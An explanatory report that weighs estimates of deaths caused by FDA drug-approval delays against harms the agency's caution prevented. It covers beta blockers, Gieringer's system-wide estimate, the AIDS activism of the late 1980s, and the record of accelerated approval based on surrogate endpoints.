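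Evidence that beta blockers could prevent deaths after a heart attack began to appear in 1974 from small trials, such as a Swedish trial of the beta blocker alprenolol in about 230 patients. Sweden had approved alprenolol for this use by about 1976. In April 1981, Norwegian researchers published a much larger trial, in nearly 1,900 patients, showing that the beta blocker timolol reduced deaths substantially. The FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors that November.

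### From 4,000 deaths to 119,000

Estimates of the deaths from this one delay range from 4,000 to 119,000. Most use the same simple calculation as Kazman's for streptokinase.

| Estimate | Lives per year | Delay | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer, FDA review only | 6,500–10,000 | 7 months | 4,000–5,800 |
| Wardell, since Sweden's approval (as of 1979) | 10,000 | 3 years | 30,000 |
| Gieringer, since the first evidence | 6,500–10,000 | 7 years | 45,000–70,000 |
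| *Wall Street Journal* editorial | – | – | 100,000 |
| Lasagna | 17,000 (implied) | 7 years | 119,000 |

Wardell's figure is the oldest. He estimated in the late 1970s that practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain since 1970, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. He gave no calculation in his 1979 article.

The annual figure of 6,500 to 10,000 for timolol came from the FDA itself, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported it on 27 November 1981. Gieringer multiplied it by seven-twelfths of a year to get the toll of the review, and by seven years to get the toll of the whole delay since 1974. The second total is twelve times the first only because it counts from an earlier date.

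The *Journal* had run an editorial headed "100,000 Killed" on 2 November, before it reported the FDA's figure. Ten years at Wardell's rate gives exactly that number, though the editorial's figure may have a different basis.

Lasagna's figure appears in the Cato Institute's *Food and Drug Administration*, a chapter of a handbook for Congress, which gives neither his method nor a reference. Dividing 119,000 by seven years gives exactly 17,000 a year. According to a column in The Patriot Post (2011), the FDA boasted in 1981 that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year, so Lasagna may have multiplied that number by seven. If so, he and Gieringer used the same delay, and the difference between 70,000 and 119,000 comes entirely from their different estimates of lives saved each year. A larger pool of eligible patients or a larger assumed benefit could explain the higher number. Gieringer's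 range is better sourced because it comes from a newspaper report published at the time.

### How well the numbers hold up

Counting from 1974 means assuming that the FDA should have acted on the small early trials, none of which tested timolol. Researchers spent part of the next seven years running the Norwegian trial, which supplied the evidence the FDA eventually used. The agency is still partly responsible for the wait. Wardell argued that because of its demands, American researchers spent about seven years re-examining what was already known about beta blockers, while researchers elsewhere had moved on to preventing deaths.

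Sweden's approval is a more defensible starting point, because it shows what a strict regulator would approve on the evidence of the time. Sweden was the one country GAO visited where approval was not much faster than in the United States. Sweden's approval came in 1976, a little over five years before the US approval in November 1981. At the FDA's rate of 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, a five-year delay would mean 32,500 to 50,000 lives lost.

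That figure still assumes that every suitable patient would have received the drug, but doctors were slow to prescribe beta blockers after heart attacks even when regulation did not prevent it. *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives*, a summary of research at the University of California, San Francisco, reports that by 2000 American patients were getting only about 55 percent of the possible benefit. The researchers blamed exaggerated fears of side effects, doctors' uncertainty and heavy marketing of a rival class of drugs. At that level of use, a five-year delay would result in about 18,000 to 27,500 deaths. By Kazman's reasoning about postponed use, many of those deaths would have occurred after the approval, in the 1980s and 1990s.

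American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol to heart attack survivors at any time after 1968. Prescribing an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved, known as off-label prescribing, is legal and was common in heart medicine. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, became the first choice for some dangerous heart rhythms before the FDA approved it for them in 1971, and an American textbook described propranolol as a treatment for angina two years before the FDA approved that use.

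But doctors had reasons not to prescribe propranolol off-label. Wardell and Lasagna note that an unapproved use would count against them in a malpractice suit, and that the manufacturer could not supply instructions or suitable doses for it. Propranolol was also unsuitable for patients with asthma or heart failure, some of whom could take the newer drugs. And there was little proof that propranolol itself prevented deaths after a heart attack until October 1981, when the organisers stopped a large American trial early because the drug was working. Some patients probably did get propranolol off-label, so the estimates are too high by that number, which nobody has counted.

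Practolol, the drug in Wardell's original claim, was already in wide use in Britain when doctors found that it damaged some patients' eyes and skin and caused abnormal tissue to form at the back of the abdomen. Gieringer's table of drug disasters lists about 1,000 British claims for injury, about 100 of them severe. The United States had roughly four times Britain's population, so similar use there might have produced some 4,000 claims, about 400 of them severe.

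The FDA's caution protected Americans from these injuries, though largely by luck, since the agency was worried about tumours. Wardell knew about the injuries when he made his estimate and still thought practolol well worth using in heart attack patients. If it would have saved 10,000 of them a year, that benefit outweighs the injuries. But many British patients took practolol for angina or high blood pressure, where the benefit was smaller and other drugs were available. The best case against the FDA's policy therefore rests on safer beta blockers such as alprenolol and timolol.

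Recent trials suggest beta blockers do much less for most heart attack patients now than they once did. Hospitals now reopen the blocked artery within hours and send patients home on drugs that lower cholesterol and prevent clots. In the REDUCE-AMI trial, published in 2024, about 5,000 patients whose hearts still pumped normally were no less likely to die or have another heart attack if they took a beta blocker. In 2025, the REBOOT trial of about 8,500 patients in Spain and Italy also found no benefit. BETAMI-DANBLOCK, a trial of about 5,600 patients in Norway and Denmark that was also published in 2025, found fewer new heart attacks among those on beta blockers but no clear difference in deaths. None of the three trials included patients with badly weakened hearts, for whom doctors still recommend the drugs.

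These results mean that the number of lives a drug saves each year depends on what else doctors can offer, so a figure from 1981 is a poor estimate for other decades. The results do not show that the drugs were useless in the 1970s, when patients had none of the modern treatments.

### Misoprostol

Kazman's estimate for misoprostol has a weaker basis. Misoprostol prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause, often in people with arthritis. The FDA approved it in December 1988 after a review of nine and a half months, when it was already available in 43 other countries. Kazman took the FDA's estimate that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year and assumed the drug would prevent 94 percent of the deaths. Over nine and a half months, that comes to about 7,400 to 14,900 deaths, which he gives as 8,000 to 15,000.

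The beta blocker trials counted deaths, but the 94 percent figure comes from a reported fifteenfold reduction in ulcers. Many ulcers never bleed or perforate, and a drug may prevent the harmless ones more easily than the deadly ones. In a trial of nearly 9,000 arthritis patients published in 1995, misoprostol reduced serious complications by about 40 percent. If deaths fell by the same proportion, the review would account for about 3,200 to 6,300 deaths, without allowing for patients who would not have taken the drug.

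## An estimate for the whole drug system: 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade

Estimates for single drugs depend on which drugs a critic chooses. In 1985 Dale Gieringer, then a policy consultant at Stanford University, tried to avoid this problem by estimating the deaths caused by delay across all new drugs. He started from the fall in American death rates since 1950, credited part of it to new drugs, and worked out how many more people would have died if those drugs had arrived later. He estimated that delays from FDA reviews caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. He compared this with the 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and injuries a decade that the FDA's strictness might have prevented.

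### How many lives new drugs saved

Gieringer took official death rates for eleven diseases in 1950, 1960 and 1977. Some of these rates were already falling before the new drugs were introduced, so he subtracted that trend. He then asked physicians and pharmacologists how much of the remaining fall was due to drugs, and chose lower figures where they disagreed. He calls the results "best guess" estimates.

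| Disease | Death rate, 1950 | Death rate, 1977 | Fall credited to drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 142.0 | 84.0 | 23–39 |
| High blood pressure | 74.8 | 24.0 | 16–33 |
| Tuberculosis | 23.4 | 1.4 | 7–14 |
| Eight other diseases | – | – | 4–16 |
| Total | – | – | 50–102 |

*Deaths per 100,000 people a year, adjusted for age.*

Stroke and high blood pressure make up more than 70 percent of the total, and Gieringer had data on them as well as opinions. From surveys, he estimated that 35 to 50 percent of Americans with high blood pressure had brought it under control between 1950 and 1976. High blood pressure played a part in 85 percent of strokes, and treatment cut a patient's risk to a third or a quarter of what it would have been. Treating every patient would therefore prevent about 60 percent of stroke deaths, so treating 35 to 50 percent of patients would prevent 21 to 30 percent.

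Later research supports his main point. An American Heart Association review concluded that drug treatment appears to be the main reason stroke deaths fell, according to Neurology Reviews' *Recent Decline in Stroke Mortality May Result From Blood Pressure Control* (2014). One piece of evidence is that the decline sped up in the 1970s, when treatment spread.

Gieringer considered the tuberculosis figure optional because the first effective drugs arrived in the 1940s. He left out cancer because he thought most of the recent cures came from better use of existing drugs.

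### What a year's delay costs

As with a single drug, a delay postpones the whole rise in benefits. Suppose new drugs save 1,000 lives in their first year, 2,000 in the second, and so on up to 5,000 in the fifth.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| One year late | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

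The loss is 5,000 lives, the same as the benefit in the final year. This holds whether the benefits grow steadily or in jumps, because the late stream contains every year of the original except the last. For a delay of *d* years that is short compared with the whole period:

lives lost over the period ≈ *d* × lives saved per year at the end of the period

By 1977, 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 people in a population of roughly 200 million meant 100,000 lives saved a year. A one-year delay would have meant about 100,000 more deaths over the 27 years, or 37,000 a decade. With 102 fewer deaths per 100,000, the figure is 76,000 a decade. Without tuberculosis, the range is 32,000 to 65,000 a decade.

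The same calculation works year by year. On the lower estimate, lives saved grew by about 3,700 a year, and a one-year delay kept patients one year's growth behind. The number of lives lost to a constant delay therefore depends on how fast drugs are improving. If they stopped improving, the delay would cause no further deaths, however many people the existing drugs were saving.

Gieringer then scaled the result to the FDA's average review time for important new drugs, which was 8 to 19 months according to reports from the early 1980s.

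| Review time | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 21,000 | 51,000 |
| 19 months | 51,000 | 120,000 |

*Lives lost per decade.*

The low estimates leave out tuberculosis and the high ones include it. The range would be 25,000 to 120,000 if tuberculosis were consistently included, and 21,000 to 103,000 if it were left out.

### The casualties that caution averted

For comparison, Gieringer listed the drug accidents worldwide since 1950 that had killed or disabled about 100 people or more. He counted about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries over thirty years. About 1,000 of each were American.

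Three disasters, including thalidomide, account for most of the total. Inhalers containing a concentrated form of the asthma drug isoproterenol killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere. Clioquinol, a diarrhoea drug, damaged the nerves of about 11,000 people in Japan and left some of them blind or crippled.

Gieringer estimates that thalidomide might have caused another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties if the FDA had allowed it onto the American market. The lower figure is based on the worldwide rate of injury and the higher one, which he takes from Peltzman, on the West German rate. An inhaler disaster on the British scale might have killed 8,000 Americans, and a clioquinol disaster on the Japanese scale would have had twice as many victims in the United States as in Japan.

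At the casualty rate of other developed countries, the United States would have suffered about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more injuries over the thirty years. That is 3,000 casualties a decade, but Gieringer rounds up in the FDA's favour, to 5,000, or 10,000 in the worst case. He does not explain how he chose these figures, but he compares the 9,000 casualties to one disaster of thalidomide's size every two or three decades. If such a disaster caused 10,000 casualties, one every two decades would give 5,000 a decade, and one every decade would give his worst case.

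He also doubts the agency deserves much credit. Thalidomide was the only one of the three drugs the FDA kept out, and more testing might not have exposed it, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show the birth defects. Nobody asked the FDA to approve the concentrated inhalers, and the deaths came from a kind of overuse that trials would not have revealed. Clioquinol was already on sale in the United States, though the FDA had stopped over-the-counter sales in 1961, nine years before Japan banned the drug. Gieringer thinks a review like the FDA's could have prevented the Japanese disaster.

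### How much the cost estimate can bear

Even the lowest estimate of lives lost to delay is twice the worst-case estimate of casualties, and Gieringer compares his result to Peltzman's ratio of about four to one. He warns that the numbers are rough, but some of his caveats weaken the estimate of lives lost more than he acknowledges.

Most of the gains in Gieringer's table came from drugs approved before 1962, when the average review took seven months. The 8 and 19 months he used are review times for important drugs after reforms two decades later. The range of 21,000 to 120,000 is therefore a projection of the lives that would be lost to review delays each decade if future drugs reduced death rates as fast as antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs had. It is not a count of people who died because of the 1962 law. Gieringer thought future drugs might do this well, and pointed out that cutting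 cancer deaths by a tenth would save 35,000 lives a year. His review times are short compared with the average for all applications, which was still over 32 months at the end of the 1980s, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

The calculation also treats every month of review as avoidable, while the list of disasters compares the FDA with foreign regulators. A consistent comparison would count only the months by which American reviews were longer than foreign ones. GAO had found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster. But the later reforms cut American reviews of important drugs by as much as 40 percent, to 19 months. That saved about a year, which would have closed much of the gap.

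The most serious problem, which Gieringer notes, is that doctors made little use of blood-pressure drugs for more than a decade, until public education campaigns in the early 1970s. In the survey of 1960–62, about 12 percent of people with high blood pressure had it under control, compared with 45 percent or more after the campaigns. If the campaigns caused most of that rise, approving the drugs a year earlier would not have brought it forward by a year. The FDA may share the blame for the slow start, because for many years it approved these drugs only for severe cases and companies could not advertise other uses.

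The table shows how much each of these points matters if the rest of the calculation stays the same.

| Change to the calculation | Lives lost per decade |
|---|---|
| None | 21,000–120,000 |
| Seven-month reviews, as before 1962 | 19,000–44,000 |
| Only a six-month gap with other countries | 16,000–38,000 |
| No credit for gains in stroke and high blood pressure after 1960 | 6,000–56,000 |

The last row is an extreme case, since approval must have had some effect on how soon doctors used the drugs. It is also the only row where the number of lives lost to delay can fall below Gieringer's worst-case estimate of casualties.

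Other omissions make his estimate too low. He counts only deaths, although blood-pressure drugs and polio vaccine also prevented a great deal of disability. He also leaves out the testing before review, and drug loss. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) includes drug loss when it considers a nine-month increase in review times. Nine months' worth of the first year's approvals would slip into the next year, and higher development costs would then reduce the number of new drugs.

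Anyone repeating the international comparison today would also have to separate delays caused by regulators from delays caused by companies. Brown University School of Public Health's *Timing is everything* (2026) reports that differences in drug availability between countries now depend more on when companies apply for approval than on how fast regulators work.

### Casualties and lives

*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* points out that Gieringer compares lives lost with "casualties", most of whom survived. If only deaths are counted, his list implies that American caution saved about 330 lives a decade. That makes the comparison look far worse for the FDA, but it ignores disabling injuries.

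The disasters on the list happened in countries that had their own drug regulators, except for thalidomide in Britain, where safety reviews began only afterwards. The list therefore measures at most what the FDA's extra strictness achieved, and is little help in estimating what would happen with no approval system at all. It also leaves out patients who took a useless medicine instead of an effective one.

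So the evidence supports Gieringer's view that slow reviews of important drugs caused more deaths than the FDA's extra caution prevented by averting known disasters. It does not show that abolishing approval, as he went on to propose, would save lives.

### Warnings in place of approval

In 1982 the arthritis drug Oraflex, which the FDA had approved on a fast track, came off the market after killing dozens of patients in Britain and 11 in the United States. Some patients said nothing else had helped them as much. Gieringer concluded that no single decision could suit everyone, because people differ in their health and the risks they will accept.

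He proposed a system of "informed choice", in which companies could sell unapproved drugs labelled "NOT FDA APPROVED", with written warnings in every package. The FDA would grade the evidence for each drug instead of sorting drugs into approved and unapproved, and would watch more closely for side effects after launch. For the riskiest drugs, patients would sign a statement that they understood the danger. Britain already did this for women who took thalidomide for Behçet's syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease.

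Gieringer argues that warnings would have prevented the big disasters about as well as approval did. His case is good for thalidomide, because a general warning against taking untested drugs in pregnancy can be given without knowing what a particular drug will do. It is weaker for isoproterenol and clioquinol, which were familiar drugs, so a warning about new drugs would not have covered them. For these he relies on warnings against heavy or prolonged use, but someone would have had to recognise the danger of isoproterenol inhalers first.

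He accepts that new drugs would probably injure more people under his system, and hopes that better labels on old drugs, which cause most drug injuries, would make up for it. He does not explain who would pay for the evidence. Companies run large trials mainly because they cannot sell a drug without them. If they could, the FDA might have little evidence to grade.

### From a rough range to "hundreds of thousands"

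Gieringer concluded that delay might take "tens of thousands of lives per decade". Economists seem to have made little use of his article, and the database EconPapers lists only seven works that cite him. Critics of the FDA have used the article for longer.

Klein and Tabarrok's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* reports that Gieringer estimated the loss of life from delay alone "to be in the hundreds of thousands". Later on the same page, it quotes his actual range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade. Multiplying that range by the four decades after 1962 gives 84,000 to 480,000, so a total in the hundreds of thousands is possible on his figures. But Gieringer never did this multiplication, and it turns a projection based on one period's progress into a death toll for another.

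Later claims often give no calculation. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) calls the result of the 1962 law "six decades of lost lives". In a 2018 interview with Life Extension Magazine, Mary Ruwart, a former drug company scientist, blamed the law for the early deaths of almost half of all Americans who had died of disease since 1962. That would be roughly 50 million people. Gieringer's highest rate would give fewer than 700,000 deaths over the same period, though Ruwart also counts drugs that never appeared.

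Some estimates also count life-years instead of deaths. According to a recent article in Reason, the FDA has deprived Americans of "hundreds of thousands of life years", which sounds like Klein and Tabarrok's claim but is much smaller. If each death means ten lost years of life, 300,000 life-years are equivalent to 30,000 deaths. One of the article's sources is a calculation that a five-year delay to a lung cancer drug that cured 1 percent of patients would result in the loss of 282,000 life-years. A surgeon writing for Science-Based Medicine dismisses this as a thought experiment because nobody showed that such a delay had happened. Every estimate of this kind is partly hypothetical, but readers need to know whether the drug is real or invented.

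The most recent figures are also the largest. In June 2026 Fox News reported on a study by Tomas Philipson, an economist who advised President Trump in his first term. The study valued cutting a year from the FDA's review of effectiveness at more than $10 trillion. Its publisher, the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, says faster approval could save hundreds of millions of years of life. At ten years per death, 200 million life-years would equal 20 million deaths, more than 160 times Gieringer's highest estimate for a decade. The group says that three weeks after the study appeared, the FDA announced a policy to speed up approvals.

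## AIDS activism and approval on early evidence

The people in Gieringer's estimate could not complain about the FDA, because nobody knew who they were. By the late 1980s, however, people with HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, expected to die of the disease, and many knew which drugs they were waiting for. Their protests helped create faster routes to approval, and the drugs approved through them are now the best evidence of what patients gain and risk when a regulator acts sooner on weaker evidence.

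### The protest at the FDA

On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 people gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, to demand faster research and approval of AIDS drugs, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, was a protest group founded in New York the year before. The protesters shut down the agency for the day, and police arrested 176 of them, according to the David Wojnarowicz Foundation's *1988 October 11 ACT UP Holds Up FDA*.

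Some protesters lay on the ground holding mock tombstones. One read "I got the placebo", and another read that its holder, as a person of colour, had been exempt from drug trials. ACT UP wanted to end trials that gave dying patients placebos, and to open trials to the women, minorities and drug users whom researchers often left out. The protesters also objected that the agency was secretive and gave people with AIDS no role in its decisions, as OutHistory's *ACT UP Demonstrations at the FDA* describes.

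One chant began "Fifty-two will die today", according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). That figure, about 19,000 deaths a year, covers everyone dying of AIDS, but a faster FDA could have helped only those for whom an effective drug existed. Such drugs included ganciclovir, which slows an eye infection that blinds AIDS patients. The FDA's advisers declined to back it in 1987 because nobody had tested it against a control group, and the agency approved it in June 1989. Patients were also importing dextran sulfate from Japan, but researchers found that the body absorbs almost none of it when it is swallowed.

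### Fast reviews for HIV drugs

The FDA had already approved one AIDS drug, AZT (zidovudine), very quickly. In a trial of 282 patients with AIDS or a severe form of HIV infection, 19 of the 137 on placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT, according to *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987). The organisers stopped the trial when only 27 patients had completed the planned 24 weeks. *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports that the drug also caused serious damage to the bone marrow, which makes blood cells.

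The FDA approved AZT on 19 March 1987 after a 107-day review, according to The Clinical Times. According to EBSCO's *AZT Treats People with AIDS*, more than 3,000 people began receiving the drug that January, before it was approved.

The FDA also reviewed later HIV drugs quickly. The table gives review times from the agency's list of HIV drugs. CD4 cells are white blood cells that HIV destroys. The last three drugs in the table are protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that the virus needs to reproduce.

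| Drug | Approved | Review time | Main evidence at approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZT | March 1987 | 3.5 months | Deaths |
| ddI (didanosine) | October 1991 | 6 months | CD4 counts |
| Saquinavir | December 1995 | 3.2 months | CD4 counts, virus in the blood |
| Ritonavir | March 1996 | 2.3 months | Deaths and new AIDS illnesses |
| Indinavir | March 1996 | 1.4 months | CD4 counts, virus in the blood |

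A typical drug review in the 1980s took more than two years, but HIV drugs spent so little time in review that nearly all of their remaining wait was for testing. The new rules of the period aimed mainly to shorten that testing.

### Four ways round the usual wait

In May 1987 the FDA issued rules on treatment use, which let doctors give a promising unapproved drug to seriously ill patients outside a trial if they had no good alternative. In October 1988, ten days after the protest, it published rules for life-threatening diseases that allowed approval after phase II, with further trials once the drug was on sale. A company could therefore skip phase III, which now takes more than three years. Officials had been working on the 1988 rules for months at the request of a White House task force, so the protest can't have been the cause, though the activists' earlier campaigning may have been.

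The third route, the parallel track, let people who could not join a trial get the drug from their doctors while the trial went on. More than 20,000 people received ddI this way before its approval, and the government formalized the policy in 1992. But a patient who can get the drug from a doctor has little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo, so the evidence may take longer to arrive.

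Accelerated approval, which the FDA adopted in December 1992, went furthest. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of survival or health, if the agency thinks the measurement is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

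### How a surrogate endpoint saves time

Suppose that 10 percent of untreated patients die within a year and a new drug would reduce this to 7.5 percent. Statisticians estimate how many patients a trial needs with a formula like this one:

patients per group ≈ 7.84 × (sum of the two groups' variances) ÷ (difference between the groups)²

The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For deaths, the variance in each group is the proportion who die times the proportion who survive. If 10 percent die in one group and 7.5 percent in the other, the variances add up to 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.075 × 0.925, or about 0.159. The difference in death rates is 0.025, so the trial needs 7.84 × 0.159 / 0.025², or about 2,000, patients in each group.

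Suppose the researchers measure CD4 counts instead. The drug raises the average count by 35 cells within three months, and the standard deviation between patients is 100 (a variance of 10,000). The formula gives 7.84 × 20,000 ÷ 35², or 128 patients in each group. If hospitals can recruit 200 patients a month, the two trials compare as follows.

| Outcome | Patients | Recruitment | Follow-up | Total time |
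|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4,000 | 20 months | 12 months | 32 months |
| CD4 count | 256 | 1.3 months | 3 months | 4.3 months |

Using the surrogate gets the drug to patients more than two years sooner, which benefits them if the drug works. But the shorter trial shows only that the drug raises CD4 counts. Although people with higher counts live longer on average, raising the count may not lengthen life. As Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a good surrogate has to predict how health changes after treatment, not just correlate with health.

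Surrogates also miss side effects. If the drug in the example prevented as many deaths as its effect on CD4 counts suggested, but fatally poisoned 3 percent of the patients who took it, deaths would rise from 10 to 10.5 percent and the CD4 results would look just as good. Similarly, some heart-rhythm drugs suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths in a trial called CAST.

### Concorde and early AZT

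AZT had helped people who were already very ill, and doctors wanted to know whether people with HIV but no symptoms should start it too. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) reported an American trial in which 33 of the 428 people on placebo developed AIDS, compared with 11 of the 453 on a low dose of AZT, over an average follow-up of only 55 weeks. This seemed to answer the question, and the FDA extended the drug's approval to people without symptoms whose CD4 counts were below 500.

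*Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994), a longer trial in Britain, Ireland and France, assigned 1,749 people without symptoms to start AZT at once or to wait until they became ill or their CD4 counts stayed low. After three years, 92 percent of those who started at once were alive, compared with 94 percent of those who waited, a difference that could have been due to chance. In both groups, 18 percent had developed AIDS or died. Yet CD4 counts were about 35 cells higher in the group that started early, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The committee advised against early AZT and warned against "uncritical use" of CD4 counts to judge long-term treatment.

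The comparison was imperfect because the organisers changed the rules in 1989, and more than 300 people in the group meant to wait went on to take AZT openly, which would hide some of any benefit from starting early. Even so, an American trial in people who already had symptoms had a similar result. *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* reports 23 deaths among 170 people who started early and 20 in a late group of about the same size.

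Concorde is only partly an example of surrogate endpoints failing, though people often cite it as one. The 1990 trial had counted cases of AIDS as well as CD4 cells, and its result was probably correct for the first year. The benefit wore off because HIV becomes resistant to a single drug. A short trial would have missed this whatever it measured. Early treatment did work once doctors had drug combinations that suppressed the virus long term, as START, a trial of about 4,700 people, showed in 2015.

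This also makes it harder to count the lives that fast approval of AZT saved. Taken alone, the drug postponed many deaths by a limited time, so multiplying lives saved per year by years of delay, as Kazman did for streptokinase, would exaggerate the benefit. Life-years would be a fairer measure.

### Second thoughts among activists

Concorde's first results came out in 1993 and dismayed many activists. Patients now had three drugs, AZT, ddI and ddC, but nobody could tell them when to start, which to take first or how much longer they would live. The Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded in 1992, began to argue that fast access was weakening the evidence. In 1994 it infuriated other AIDS groups by asking the FDA not to give saquinavir accelerated approval on the data then available, and by calling for a large trial that would count deaths and illnesses.

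The FDA approved saquinavir the next year on surrogate evidence. Later events gave both sides some support. The body absorbed so little of the first version that the manufacturer replaced it two years later, but a later trial showed that saquinavir reduced deaths when patients took it with ddC. The case for speed was stronger for indinavir. In a trial of 1,156 patients published in 1997, adding indinavir to two older drugs cut the share who died or developed AIDS from 11 to 6 percent. The surrogate evidence had correctly predicted a benefit, and waiting for that trial would have kept an effective drug from most patients for more than a year.

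### The record of accelerated approval

Between 1992 and 2021 the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals, and half had become full approvals after a median of 3.2 years, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Most were for cancer drugs, where the usual surrogates are tumour shrinkage and the time before a tumour grows again. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022. (One drug can have several, for different cancers.)

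| Status in August 2024 | Number | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 102 | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 3.8 years |
| Still waiting | 34 | – |

Full approval does not mean that a drug lengthens life. Of the 102 successes, only 34 had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

A study in *JAMA* looked at the 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, all of which had more than five years to be confirmed. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that 43 percent had shown longer survival or better quality of life, although the FDA had given 63 percent full approval. The abstract, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, adds that seven had no results yet, so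 about half of the approvals with results had a proven benefit.

Some of the other drugs may work too. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes the two groups' survival more alike. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better results in everyday practice for most of the drugs studied. But most of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and they did not assign patients at random, so healthier patients may have received the newer drugs.

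Regular approvals can also rest on weak evidence of survival. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* found that only 32 percent of the 392 cancer approvals of every kind from 2006 to 2023 had shown longer survival. Most approvals for adult cancers over the past two decades were regular approvals that widened a drug's use on surrogate evidence, according to a *JAMA* study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A company with a regular approval does not have the same duty to confirm the benefit afterwards as one with an accelerated approval.

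### What early access was worth

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, made the kind of calculation that Gieringer could not. For 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020, they estimated how many people on Medicare, the American insurance programme for those over 65, received each drug between its accelerated approval and its full approval or withdrawal. They used trial results to work out how much longer those people lived.

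About 179,000 people received the drugs early and gained about 76,000 life-years, or five months each on average. But 68 percent of the gain came from just three approvals, of immune therapies for melanoma and lung cancer and a chemotherapy drug for lung cancer. More than half of the patients took drugs that had not been shown to lengthen life, and 17 percent took drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each life-year.

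Kaltenboeck and colleagues quote another estimate, a gain of 263,000 life-years among 911,000 patients of all ages, or about three and a half months each. Both figures measure what patients would have lost if the FDA had waited. They are better grounded than the earlier estimates of deaths from delay because they use real dates, patient numbers and trial results for each drug. At ten life-years per death, the Medicare figure equals about 7,600 deaths over roughly a decade. That is well below Gieringer's range, but it covers only cancer drugs and older patients.

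Both estimates are probably too high in one respect. They assume that the confirmatory trials would have taken just as long if the drugs had not been on sale, but patients join trials more readily when they cannot get the drug elsewhere.

### A success and a failure

Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the standard example of a surrogate that worked. It blocks the single abnormal protein that drives this blood cancer. In early trials the drug returned patients' blood counts to normal, and in many patients the cells with the faulty chromosome that produces the protein largely disappeared. The FDA approved it in May 2001 after a review of about ten weeks. In the confirmatory trial, 83 percent of the patients assigned to imatinib were alive ten years later. The surrogate was reliable because it measured the cause of the disease and the effect was too large to be due to chance.

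Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, had much weaker support. In a trial of 463 women, 36 percent of those on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55 percent of those on placebo. The FDA took this as a sign that babies would be healthier and granted accelerated approval in 2011. The confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, took until 2019 and found that the drug neither reduced early births nor benefited the babies. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market for another 30 months, until April 2023.

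Twelve years is long even for a failed drug. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) describes four cancer uses that the FDA approved early and later withdrew. The first bad result became public between 12 and 113 months after approval, and withdrawal took between one and 47 months more.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although its advisers had voted against regular approval. Three of the advisers then resigned. Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants this approval, and it can withdraw a failed drug more quickly. Companies must report on these trials every 180 days. The first contested withdrawal under the new law, of a blood cancer drug, took seven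 months.

The FDA said in draft guidance in January 2025 that it "generally intends" to use the first of these powers (Gibson Dunn, *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval*, 2025). A trial counts as under way if it has begun enrolling patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date. The figures from Tibau and colleagues support the policy. Drugs whose confirmatory trials were already running at accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Part of that gap may be because companies start trials sooner for drugs they are confident in.

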